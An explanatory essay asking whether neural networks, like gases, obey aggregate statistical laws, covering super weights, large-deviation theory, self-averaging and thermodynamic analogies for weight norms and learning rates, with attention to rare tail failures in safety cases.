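# Whether neural networks are predictable in aggregate as statistical mechanics makes gases predictable

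## What does it mean to compare a neural network to a gas?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, with each signal scaled by the strength of its connection, called a weight, and sends on a result that depends on the total. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights, and nobody can tell what such a model will do by reading them. Some researchers hope instead to use laws that describe the network as a whole, much as a few laws give the pressure and temperature of a gas even though nobody can track all its molecules. Numbers that summarise a whole system, such as a gas's pressure or a network's average error, are called macroscopic quantities.

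### Weights, training and tests

Developers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write a network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the long list of adjustable numbers. Developers first draw θ at random. Training then adjusts θ step by step until the outputs come close to the desired ones on a large collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training for language models. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives the model its broad base of information, and post-training refines it for particular uses, partly by rewarding the outputs that people want.

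Training a language model reduces its loss, which is its average prediction error over many tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Researchers often report the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

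Loss is of little use for judging whether a model can do chemistry, so developers also report benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. Both are averages, and an average can be excellent even when a few cases go very badly. A model that handles 999,999 requests properly and helps with a poisoning on the millionth has a nearly perfect score. Such rare, extreme cases form the tail of the distribution, and they matter a great deal in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

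The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. Some test questions have leaked into the training data, and many benchmarks cover only a narrow set of tasks. The gap is also partly due to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers tested a model on and those it receives in use.

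### The case for the comparison

In 2024, Boris Hanin, a mathematical physicist at Princeton University, said in Princeton Engineering's *Statistics start to untangle AI networks* that it is "quite possible to describe broadly the large-scale properties of neural networks" in the way the ideal gas law describes those of gases by relating pressure, volume and temperature. For example, anyone can say that turning up a thermostat will raise the air pressure in a closed room, though nobody can predict the path of a single air molecule. Hanin credited the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent random quantities settles near a fixed value, so he took the size of modern networks as a reason for confidence.

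Hanin had a practical use in mind. Large networks work well only if their design is carefully tuned, and tuning by trial and error gets more expensive as they grow. Engineers built steam engines by tinkering, decades before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and he thinks AI is still in that phase. He blamed this reliance on trial and error for part of the cost of aligning large models, or getting them to behave as people intend.

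Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of research with Hanin, tell the same history at greater length. Thermodynamics began as a set of rules about steam that people found by measurement. Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later derived those rules from the statistics of molecules, in the theory called statistical mechanics. Roberts and Yaida conclude that a system can become easier to describe in theory when it has a great many simple parts. Networks even have an advantage over gases, because engineers build the neurons and know exactly how each one works, while the existence of molecules was once a controversial conjecture.

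In the same pages, Roberts and Yaida write that training tunes a network's components very finely, and that the network needs those particular tunings to produce anything useful. This complicates the comparison with a gas, because nobody tunes the molecules in a steam engine. Stirring the steam leaves you with the same steam, but shuffling the weights of a trained network would destroy it. So the law of large numbers does not carry over just because there are many weights, and someone has to show which averages still hold after the tuning.

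### An argument about large numbers

The comparison took a more combative form in a 2026 online exchange about AI safety. One participant was responding to the claim that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers, the size of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The participant answered that this was much like claiming that humans cannot secure an engine containing 10²³ gas molecules. Large ensembles often obey laws far simpler than a description of every member.

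The first reply was that a few weights may matter far more than any molecule does. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Setting a handful of the 1.28 billion weights in OLMo-1B, an open language model, to zero raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. In the seven-billion-weight version, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which is about as good as a blind guess among 42,000 tokens. Retraining only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, with the rest frozen, lowered its score on a four-choice test from about 61% to 26%, where guessing gets 25%. Retraining 4,096 randomly chosen weights in one type of layer, with the critical ones left out, raised the score to 64%. The result depended heavily on which weights were retrained, whereas no set of 4,096 molecules matters that much in a room full of air.

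The effect appeared in all five models for which earlier researchers had located the critical weights by tracing spikes in the network's internal signals. In five others, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone and saw no measurable damage, possibly because size is a poor guide to where the critical weights are. They also cite earlier work in which researchers deleted 30–50% of a language model's weights, without retraining, before performance collapsed. All but a very few weights are therefore about as dispensable as molecules in a gas.

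The objector said that this makes networks chaotic. Another participant doubted it, because a network whose behaviour changed drastically with small changes in its weights would be very hard to train. The objector then narrowed the claim to say that small changes can produce large differences in behaviour under some conditions. The experiments on critical weights do not settle this, since setting a very large weight to zero is a big change to that weight. They do show that some weights matter far more than others, so a simple appeal to large numbers does not work.

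Other replies accepted that laws might exist but doubted that they would help. No AI will ever move faster than light, but that constraint, though reliable, does nothing about the dangers people have in mind. Humans also struggle to secure tanks of gas and nuclear material. Bulk chemistry can surprise chemists too, because one rare microscopic event can change what happens to the bulk. Some drug molecules can pack into more than one kind of crystal, and a laboratory may make one form for years until a seed of a more stable form appears somewhere by chance. After that, the old form may be very hard to make again. Chemists at least control the conditions of their reactions closely, because they want the same product every time, whereas AI developers want a system that copes with whatever its users bring. One participant expected AI behaviour to become harder to predict as models grew and worked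 for longer in more varied settings.

The most telling reply was that predicting a network is more like predicting the weather than predicting a planet's heat balance. A physicist can estimate the Earth's average temperature from incoming sunlight and outgoing heat without knowing whether it will rain in Oslo three weeks from now. Only some things about the atmosphere are predictable, and whether those are the ones that matter depends on what one needs to know.

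The man who had made the comparison agreed with many of these points and disputed only the argument from large numbers. Most of the difficulties on the list would be just as bad in a system with far fewer parts, he answered, so the number of parts cannot be what causes them. He also expected the objects worth studying to be at a much higher level than individual weights, as pressure is at a much higher level than individual molecules. He is right that the number of parts is not the cause. Hidden complexity is also less of a problem than in a gas, because researchers can read every weight exactly and rerun an experiment at will. But refuting a bad argument for pessimism does not establish a law, and he did not claim to have found one.

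In the same exchange, he suggested that results in the style of statistical mechanics, such as results about the order in which a network learns patterns under a given training algorithm, would hold however intelligent the trained system was. A critic objected that if a result holds equally for a network trained on sensible text and one trained on garbage, it cannot explain behaviour that only sensible text produces. The reply was that this is true of the older theories, but that mean-field theory, which replaces individual neurons with the statistical distribution of all of them, does take the data into account. The critic still thought it did so only very coarsely.

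### A more definite version

Another writer in the same online community gave the comparison some testable content. We can predict that pre-training will move a model's outputs towards the probabilities a good statistician would give after seeing the training text, even though nobody can predict how each weight will move. Training removes outputs that are far from those probabilities, much as a pocket of high pressure in a gas disperses. For example, if A is followed by B in a text and A then appears again, the model will often continue with B. This pattern is common in all sorts of text, so we can expect the behaviour without knowing which weights produce it.

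Suppose that in some context c the true probabilities of the next token are q and the model gives p. The expected error is −Σ q log p. It exceeds its minimum by D(c) = Σ q log(q/p), which is zero only when p equals q. Training lowers the average of D(c) over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in the data. A context that makes up a billionth of the data therefore contributes a billionth of its D(c) to the average, and one that never occurs contributes nothing, so the "pressure" is much weaker on strange text than on ordinary text.

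The note acknowledges this limit. The process leaves a network some freedom outside the training data, so machinery that an adversary deliberately built there could survive. The note also lists exceptions to the gas laws, including flow through microscopic channels, turbulence, shock waves, and phase transitions such as condensation. It recommends the usual engineering practice of avoiding dependence on such conditions or keeping that dependence under control. This works for gases because engineers know fairly well where the exceptions occur, but a chatbot user can reach unusual conditions with a single odd request.

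### Four different averages

The obvious population to average over in a tank of gas is its molecules. A neural network has at least four populations: its weights, the inputs people give it, the repeated training runs that could have produced it, and the copies of it in use. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that the most lawful quantities in deep learning are typically aggregates "over many weights and samples". Weights and samples are separate populations, and a predictable average over one does not guarantee a predictable average over the other.

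*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described…* (2025) derives a relation with exactly the form of the ideal gas law, in which half the sum of the squared weights takes the place of volume. The relation holds even though the weights, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas, depend strongly on one another. But it concerns networks whose loss stays the same when all those weights are multiplied by the same positive number, so the "volume" could double without changing how well the network predicts. Conversely, setting a handful of critical weights among a billion to zero hardly changes the average weight but raises the perplexity a thousandfold.

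Loss and benchmark scores are averages over inputs, with the weights held fixed. Two such averages can change by very different amounts. The damage that multiplied the larger OLMo model's perplexity by about 4,400 lowered its score on the four-choice test only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because choosing the most likely of four answers is much easier than producing fluent text. An average over test questions also may not match the average over what users ask, and neither describes rare, extreme cases.

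Aggregate behavior can also mean the average over training runs. A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so changing the seed repeats the same recipe with different random choices. Suppose that half of all runs produced a network with some skill and half produced one without it. The average over many runs would be a steady 50%, but no single network would be near that average. Two tanks of gas filled in the same way have nearly the same pressure because a gas is self-averaging, meaning that one large sample has nearly the same macroscopic quantities as the average over all samples. If networks are self-averaging too, tests on one network are informative about others trained by the same recipe.

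Copies of a model in use look the most like molecules, since a company may run one model for millions of people at once. Suppose a million copies each fail with probability one in a thousand, independently of one another. About 0.1% will fail, give or take 0.003 percentage points. The law of large numbers makes the share this predictable only if the copies are close to independent. But they share all their weights, so a request that makes one fail is likely to make the others fail too. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of any two copies raises the typical fluctuation a hundredfold, to about 0.3 percentage points, and adding more copies does not shrink it.

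Whether networks are predictable in aggregate is therefore several questions. Do the weights obey laws of their own, and do those laws help predict behaviour? Can theory calculate what a very wide network will learn? How well can developers forecast a language model's loss before training it, and can they predict benchmark scores from the loss? How closely do two runs of the same training recipe agree? The hardest question is whether rare behaviour is predictable. Simon and colleagues say the theory they hope for prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, but a safety case may need a bound on something that happens once in a million requests.

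## Why is a gas predictable, and how far does that cover rare events?

Physicists can calculate the odds of events in a gas that are far rarer than one in a million without observing one. The calculation uses much the same assumptions as the ideal gas law. Matter that violates one of these assumptions can be much harder to predict, even when it has just as many molecules.

### What the gas law assumes

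The University of Oxford thermodynamics lecture *The structure of scientific reasoning and the nature of the physical world* derives Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. The lecture assumes a large, fixed number N of identical parts that move independently and whose possible states could in principle be counted. In brief, the number of places a molecule could be is proportional to the volume V. Because the molecules move independently, the number of arrangements of all N is proportional to Vᴺ. Entropy S is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so S = Nk ln V plus terms that do not involve V. Pressure p equals the temperature T times the rate at which entropy grows with volume at fixed energy. That rate is Nk/V, so pV = NkT, the ideal gas law.

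The law is the same whether the parts are particles bouncing off the walls or quantum waves filling the whole chamber, and whether they move slowly or close to the speed of light. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a theory of networks, since a law can hold even if our picture of the parts is wrong. But the law depends mostly on the molecules being independent. If the position of each molecule restricted the others, the count would no longer be Vᴺ.

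Predicting a gas also depends on the assumption that its parts are alike. In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger argued that in physics a single well-ordered configuration of atoms produces lawful behaviour only if it repeats a great many times, as in a crystal or a gas. He thought living things were different, because in them a small group of atoms could have orderly effects without such repetition. A trained network seems closer to a living thing than to a gas, since it stops working if someone shuffles its weights.

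Molecules influence one another when they collide, but in a thin gas, two that have just collided are unlikely to meet again soon. Boltzmann therefore treated the velocities of molecules about to collide as unrelated, an assumption called molecular chaos. Dekkers and Landsman give it a precise meaning in *Irreversibility and randomness*. In models of hard spheres that obey Newton's laws, it means that each particle's starting state is drawn independently from the same distribution. So there is an argument for independence in a gas, and physicists don't have to assume it just because there are many molecules.

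Collisions pass energy around but leave the total unchanged, and an isolated gas soon settles into equilibrium, where its macroscopic quantities stop changing. The philosopher Maudlin points out that the gas laws relate these quantities at equilibrium, and do not describe a gas that has just started to rush out of one half of a box. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, writes that the final state depends only on the gas's internal energy, on constraints such as the container, and on outside fields such as gravity. A few numbers are therefore enough to describe that state. He treats the tendency to settle as something thermodynamics presupposes, and explaining it as a separate task. Air in a box also keeps no usable trace of its past. The University of Maryland's *Disorder grants a memory to quantum spins* gives the example of a box with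 a barrier in the middle, where soon after someone removes the barrier, nobody can tell which side a given molecule came from.

### Why the averages hold steady

Suppose each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, independently of the rest. On average, N/2 are in the left half. Each molecule contributes a variance of 1/4 to that count, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the total variance is N/4 and the typical fluctuation is √N/2. Dividing by the average gives a relative fluctuation of 1/√N.

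With 100 molecules, the left half of a container holds 50, give or take 5, a fluctuation of 10%. With a million, it holds 500,000, give or take 500, or 0.1%. With 10²³, the typical fluctuation is about 160 billion molecules, but that is only three parts in a trillion of the average, far too little for a pressure gauge to register. TU Delft's *Large numbers* notes that the same square-root rule applies to sums of many other random quantities, whatever their distribution, though the number of terms needed depends somewhat on the distribution.

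The laws of thermodynamics are therefore not strictly true, as Maxwell recognised. They hold with a probability so close to one that the difference is negligible, and Myrvold calls the conditions under which this happens the "quasi-deterministic regime". Outside it, he argues, repeated measurements of temperature would give a spread of values, and it would make no sense to speak of a single temperature. A proposed macroscopic quantity of a network could also vary from one measurement to the next, and then there would be no single value for a law to describe.

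Even when typical fluctuations are small, their size is a poor guide to how likely rare events are. If we knew only the average and the variance, the best general guarantee would be Chebyshev's inequality. For 1,000 molecules, it caps the chance of either half holding 60% or more at 2.5%. The true chance is about 3 in 10 billion, but calculating it requires knowing more about the molecules than their average and variance.

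### The odds of a lopsided gas

Mathematicians call the missing piece the theory of large deviations, which concerns fluctuations far from the average. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, argues that physicists had been using it for more than a century without the name, whenever they calculated an entropy. Its central formula is

P(average ≈ a) ≈ exp(−N I(a)),

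where I(a), the rate function, measures how strongly increasing N suppresses the value a. It is zero at the typical value and positive at values whose probability falls exponentially with N.

For molecules in two halves of a box, we can find I by counting. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign N molecules to the halves, all equally likely, and N!/[(rN)! ((1−r)N)!] of them put a share r on the left. Touchette does this calculation for random bits, which are mathematically the same thing. Replacing each factorial n! with Stirling's approximation, nⁿe⁻ⁿ, gives

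I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

At r = 0.5 this is zero. At r = 0.6 it is about 0.020.

For 100 molecules, the formula gives a chance of roughly e⁻², or 13%, of finding 60% on the left. For 1,000 molecules the chance is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, and for 10²³ it is about one in 10 to the power 8.7 × 10²⁰. The formula is accurate only to leading order because it drops factors that change more slowly than the exponential. The exact chances of finding 60% or more on the left are 2.8% for 100 molecules and 1.4 in 10 billion for 1,000. As N grows, the error in the exponent becomes smaller relative to the exponent itself.

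We can calculate these figures without observing a lopsided gas, assuming only that each molecule is equally likely to be on either side and that the molecules are independent. Cramér's theorem extends this to averages of other independent, identically distributed quantities, so the distribution of a single part determines the tail of the average's distribution. Let X be the contribution of one part, and let λ(k) be the logarithm of the average of eᵏˣ. If λ(k) is finite, then I(a) is the largest value of ka − λ(k) over all k.

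A bell curve fitted to the ordinary fluctuations would be less accurate. It replaces I(r) with 2(r − 0.5)², which is nearly right at 60% but too small further out. For 1,000 molecules with 90% on the left, it overestimates the probability by a factor of nearly 10²¹. Overestimating the probability of a rare event is the safer error, but a bell curve can also underestimate it in other cases.

Touchette gives an example of that, in which the sizes of the parts follow a power law, so very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the variance is finite, the average still approaches a fixed value and its ordinary fluctuations still follow a bell curve, but the rate function is zero everywhere. If the chance of a part exceeding x falls as 1/x³, the chance that the average of N parts is too high by a fixed amount falls only as 1/N², because a single enormous part is enough to cause it.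 Ten times as many parts therefore make the event only 100 times rarer. In the gas, no single molecule can distort the count this way, because each adds at most one, and going from 100 molecules to 1,000 made the 60% event 200 million times rarer.

Dependence can be just as damaging. In another of Touchette's examples, each random bit depends on the one before it. If a bit has a 75% chance of repeating the previous one, the average share of ones is still 50%, and the typical fluctuation in a long sequence is only about 1.7 times as large as with independent bits. But 100 ones in a row are about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. Someone who checked only the average and the ordinary spread could easily miss this change in the tail.

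### The Boltzmann factor

A gas in contact with its surroundings can also take energy from them. The probability that the gas is in a particular microscopic state of energy E is proportional to the Boltzmann factor, exp(−E/kT), where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. This again follows from counting arrangements. If a small system takes energy E from its surroundings, their entropy falls by E/T, which multiplies the number of arrangements available to them by exp(−E/kT).

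A state whose energy is 10kT above another's is about 22,000 times less likely, and one 20kT above is nearly 500 million times less likely. Warming the system by 10% makes the 20kT state about six times as likely relative to the lower one. Chemists use a similar rule to estimate the rates of slow reactions. They measure the rate at high temperatures, where the reaction is fast, and extrapolate to the temperature they care about. This works if the reaction proceeds the same way at both temperatures.

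The rule applies to single microscopic states, and a great many states can have the same energy. Touchette points out that the Boltzmann factor is not a large deviation formula, even though both are exponentials. The probability that a gas has energy u per molecule is proportional to the factor multiplied by the number of states with that energy, which gives exp(N[s(u) − u/kT]), where s(u) is the entropy per molecule in units of k. A molecule needs more energy to be in steam than in water, but steam has far more possible arrangements, and at the boiling point the two effects balance.

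### Matter that is harder to predict

That balance is an example of a phase transition, and it changes the shape of the rate function. Touchette explains that a rate function can have several low points. The lowest is the equilibrium state, while a higher one is a metastable state, where matter can stay for a long time before moving to equilibrium. If two points tie for lowest, the law of large numbers can fail.

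His example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. At high temperatures, about half point up and half point down. Below a critical temperature, most point the same way, either up or down. The average direction over many samples is then zero, though hardly any sample is near zero.

The tail also shrinks more slowly as N grows. In the two-dimensional model below the critical temperature, the probability of an in-between value falls as exp(−a√N) instead of exp(−bN), because most of the energy needed to make a patch of down spins among up spins lies along its edge, and the edge grows with √N. If a and b were both 0.02, then for a million spins the first formula would give about 2 in a billion and the second e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. An estimate that assumed independence would therefore greatly underestimate the probability, even with this many spins.

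A liquid that would have lower energy as a crystal can still take years to crystallize, because it is metastable. Forming a crystal of radius r lowers the energy in proportion to the crystal's volume but raises it in proportion to its surface area. The net change is 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³g, where σ is the surface energy per unit area and g is the energy reduction per unit volume. This rises to a maximum of 16πσ³/(3g²) at r = 2σ/g and then falls. Crystals smaller than this radius usually dissolve, so crystallization depends on a chance fluctuation that makes one larger.

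The waiting time grows roughly as the exponential of the barrier divided by kT. If the barrier is 66kT instead of 60kT, the wait is about 400 times longer, which could turn a day into 13 months. Because the barrier depends on σ cubed, an error of about 3% in σ is enough to change the barrier by that much. Dust or a stray seed crystal can lower it by much more. Physicists therefore have a rule for these rare events, but using it requires very accurate inputs.

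A turbulent flow takes in energy through large eddies and loses it as heat in small ones, so it does not reach equilibrium while something keeps driving it. Liu (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics*, describes the theory of systems at or near equilibrium as mostly settled, and the treatment of systems far from it as the main open problem. The eddies also make vast numbers of molecules move together, so the flow has far fewer independent parts than molecules. The ideal gas law works well in each cubic centimetre of a storm, but it cannot be used to predict when the next gust will arrive.

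### When one sample does not represent the rest

Some materials have randomness frozen into them, such as impurities in fixed places. Two samples made in the same way then differ permanently, and the question is whether this matters for their macroscopic quantities. In exact terms, a quantity O is self-averaging if its relative variance across samples,

R = Var(O)/⟨O⟩²,

goes to zero as the samples get larger, where ⟨O⟩ is the average over all samples.

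*Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1995) recounts an argument by the physicist Brout for why this usually happens. If a large sample is divided into n blocks, each much bigger than the distance over which parts of the sample influence one another, the blocks are nearly independent, so the variance of their average falls as 1/n. But at a critical point, that distance becomes as large as the sample, so the sample can't be divided this way.

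Wiseman and Domany tested this with simulated magnets in which the strength of the bonds between spins was random. Far from the critical temperature, all four quantities they examined were self-averaging, including energy and magnetisation. At the critical temperature, magnetisation was no longer self-averaging, and its relative variation between samples was about as great for large samples as for small ones. The variance of the energy still fell with size, but more slowly than it did far from the critical temperature. Whether a system is self-averaging therefore depends on the quantity measured and the conditions.

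Some materials are not self-averaging over a range of temperatures. In a spin glass, some pairs of spins, at random, tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011) notes that spin glasses are not self-averaging anywhere in their ordered phase. *Self-averaging in many-body quantum systems out of equilibrium* (2019) even reports cases in which the relative variance grows exponentially with the size of the system.

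Whether a system looks predictable sometimes depends on which quantity is measured. In a standard model of a thin disordered wire, the conductance, which measures how easily current flows, is not self-averaging. *Scattering theory of transport through disordered magnets* (2019) finds the same pattern in disordered magnets, where the relative variance of the conductance rises with length but that of its logarithm falls. In a simple model of why this happens, each stretch of wire multiplies the current by a random factor. The conductance is then a product of many factors, and its average depends heavily on a few wires that conduct unusually well. Its logarithm is a sum, so the law of large numbers applies.

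The wires suggest that how closely two networks trained by the same recipe agree may also depend on which quantity researchers measure.

### A question about an ordinary gas

The gas laws do not predict every macroscopic feature of a gas, even at equilibrium. Kwa (2024) gives an example in *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, a question on the online forum LessWrong. A one-metre cube holds one mole of argon, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, at room temperature. A forecaster with unlimited computing power knows every atom's position and velocity, except that one atom's position is off by an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. Kwa asks whether the forecaster can say, with better than 51% confidence, which half of the box will hold more atoms 20 seconds later.

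Kwa thought not, because colliding balls are a textbook case of chaos. Another member of the forum expected more than 99.999% accuracy, because so many molecules should have some structure that stays predictable. A third used a published growth rate for small disturbances to estimate that the error would multiply by at least e every time an atom crossed the box, which would happen about 400 times a second. The error would reach its maximum after about a tenth of a second.

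The best objection was that standing sound waves in the box might last long enough for a forecaster to predict from them which side would be fuller. Moving one atom by an angstrom hardly changes these waves at the start. Nobody in the discussion knew how fast they fade, and the forecaster's accuracy depends on it. Suppose a single wave accounted for the whole imbalance. If it lost half its amplitude every two seconds, a thousandth would remain after 20 seconds, and the forecaster would be right about 50.03% of the time. If it took ten seconds to lose half, a quarter would remain, and the forecaster could be right up to 58% of the time. The claimed 99.999% would require a wave that barely faded.

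The square-root rule implies that the count on either side will typically be within about 400 billion atoms of half, or roughly one part in a trillion. It doesn't determine which side will have more, so a question about the whole box can be unanswerable even though it is macroscopic. Pressure is predictable because the tiny imbalance hardly affects it, whereas the answer to Kwa's question depends entirely on that imbalance.

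### What a theory of networks would need

To match what statistical mechanics does for gases, a theory of neural networks would have to supply:

- **A law for the average.** It should relate a few macroscopic quantities to one another, hold for networks that nobody has yet built, and come with the conditions under which it fails.
- **A reason for independence.** Someone has to show which parts, inputs, training runs or copies vary nearly independently, and why.
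- **A rule for the tail.** This would be a counterpart to the rate function or the Boltzmann factor, something researchers can calculate or measure before the rare event happens. An average and a typical spread cannot take its place.

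## Do a network's weights obey anything like a gas law?

The weights of some networks obey the relation mentioned earlier, which has the same form as the ideal gas law. It connects the overall size of the weights to settings that developers choose before training. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) derived it and tested it on image-recognition networks.

### How training produces a temperature

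Developers train most networks with some version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer picks a small random batch of training examples and calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η controls how far they move. Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If w is the list of all the weights and g is the gradient, one step is

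w → w − η(g + λw),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

Because each batch is a random sample, g equals the gradient for the whole training set plus noise. If the learning rate stays fixed and the network cannot fit every example perfectly, the noise persists and the weights keep moving among regions of low loss. Eventually the share of time they spend in each region stops changing. These shares form a stationary distribution, which corresponds to a gas at equilibrium.

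We can work out its shape for a single weight x. The slope of the loss, L′, carries x downhill, while noise of variance σ² spreads it from crowded places to emptier ones. If ρ is the probability density, the two flows are ηL′ρ and (η²σ²/2)ρ′. They cancel when ρ′/ρ = −L′/T, where T = ησ²/2. The solution is

ρ ∝ exp(−L/T).

This is the Gibbs distribution from physics, with loss in place of energy. A higher learning rate or noisier gradients act like a higher temperature, so the network spends more time at high loss.

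### Pressure and volume

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. If you double all the weights just before such a layer, the layer cancels the change. A network is scale-invariant if its output depends only on the proportions among its adjustable weights, not on their overall size. The usual measure of that size is the norm r, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

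The weights can be represented as an arrow of length r in a space with d dimensions, one for each weight. Stretching the arrow does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step makes the arrow slightly longer. Weight decay shortens it, and its length settles where the two effects balance.

The gradient also shrinks in proportion to 1/r as the arrow grows. What matters for the network's behaviour is therefore the effective learning rate, η/r². In one step, noise of variance σ² in each of the d − 1 directions at right angles to the arrow adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r², and weight decay removes about 2ηλr². Setting these equal gives

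r² = (η/r²) σ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

Sadrtdinov and colleagues define the pressure p as λ, the volume V as r²/2, and the temperature T as half the effective learning rate times σ². The equation then becomes pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. In a gas, R would be the number of molecules times Boltzmann's constant, so weights take the place of molecules.

Suppose a developer doubles the weight decay while keeping the effective learning rate and the noise the same. T does not change, so V halves and the norm falls by a factor of about 1.41, for example from 10 to 7.1. If the developer keeps the ordinary learning rate fixed instead, the smaller norm raises the effective learning rate and therefore T, so the norm falls by a factor of only about 1.19.

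In the first case, the network's behaviour does not change, because the odds of each direction of the arrow depend only on T.

### Why the law survives interactions

Sadrtdinov and colleagues find this match with the gas law striking because the weights interact so strongly. The energy of an ideal gas is a sum with one term for each molecule, but the loss of a network can't be split into one term for each weight, because the effect of changing one weight depends on many others.

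The law still holds because the number of possible arrangements is proportional to a power of the volume, as it is in a gas, where N molecules gave Vᴺ. The possible arrows of length r form a sphere whose surface area is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹, or V to the power (d − 1)/2. Interactions among the weights make some directions far more likely than others, but scale invariance makes the same directions more likely at every length, so the interactions don't change the power of V.

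So this law depends on a symmetry rather than on the independence behind the gas law. It doesn't require many weights, and in one simulation it held for a function of just three weights. It is therefore poor evidence that networks become predictable because they are large.

### Assumptions and tests

The simplest version of the theory makes four assumptions:

- The gradient noise follows a bell curve.
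- The noise is equally strong in every direction at right angles to the weights, wherever the arrow points.
- The network is fully scale-invariant.
- The steps are small enough to treat training as continuous motion.

Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. The gas law still holds as long as the total noise stays constant, but the Gibbs formula needs a function of both the loss and the noise in place of the loss. Nobody has an explicit expression for this function in a realistic network, so we cannot yet use the formula to calculate how likely training is to produce some unusual set of weights.

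For the main experiment, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 43,692 adjustable weights, and normalisation layers made it fully scale-invariant. Each run lasted a million steps and used a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The norm settled close to the predicted value except at the largest settings, where the steps were too long to treat as continuous motion.

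These predictions used the noise measured in each run, which varied with the settings. The theory does not predict that variation. The researchers suggest treating such a network like a real gas, for which physicists multiply the ideal law by a correction factor.

They also tested a prediction about entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread out as they wander. In thermodynamics, formulas called Maxwell relations connect changes in entropy to changes in quantities such as pressure and temperature. For training with a fixed learning rate, the corresponding formula is

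∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2.

The researchers estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 snapshots of the weights. After smoothing, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. For a simpler network, the error on CIFAR-10 averaged 6.1%, with a maximum of 17.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it averaged 12.3%, with a maximum of 23.3%.

The entropy test is a useful consistency check but not strong independent evidence for thermodynamics. Its formula follows if the norm obeys its own law and the distribution of directions depends only on the product ηλ, as earlier researchers had already reported.

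The theory did less well on more ordinary networks. One had 176,152 weights, more than 99% of them scale-invariant, and its norm was consistently larger than predicted. Another was wide enough to fit every training example. At low learning rates, its gradient noise faded during training, so it never reached a stationary state, much like a gas cooling towards absolute zero. Developers also rarely keep the learning rate fixed, and they usually train language models with more elaborate methods, such as Adam, that the theory does not yet cover.

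### A river valley

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, apply thermodynamics to language models that are still improving. They picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight. Earlier research suggested that this landscape resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. Their simplified version has two dimensions:

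L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Here y is the position along the river, x is the distance from its middle, c is the height of the riverbed and a is the steepness of the sides. Training bounces the weights quickly from side to side while they drift slowly downstream. The bouncing is fast enough to reach equilibrium at each point along the river, as gas in a cylinder does when a piston moves slowly.

At equilibrium, the average of x² is about ησ²/(2a), so bouncing raises the average loss by about ησ²/4. The steepness a cancels out because the weights bounce less far between steeper sides. This is the same result as the equipartition theorem in physics, under which every vibration in a warm object has the same average energy, however stiff the spring. The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, which therefore acts as a temperature.

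Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate over the last 1,000 to a final value, η, that differed between runs. For the higher values of η, the loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, so ending at 0.0006 instead of 0.0003 raised the loss by about 0.033. This is only modest evidence, since many other theories would also give a nearly straight line over such a small range. The loss was lowest when η was about 0.00005. Below that, it rose again, which the researchers attribute to cooling the network too fast for the bouncing to die down.

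They also used the slope of the line to estimate that the model has about five million steep directions, or 4% of the total. The estimate depends on replacing Adam with a simpler training method in the calculation.

The theory is more useful for choosing a learning-rate schedule. A high learning rate moves the network downstream faster, but a low one reduces the bouncing, so developers often hold the rate steady and lower it near the end. For the simplified valley, the best way to lower it is to halve it at once and then follow

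η(t) = (η/2)/(1 + t/h), with h = 2/(aη).

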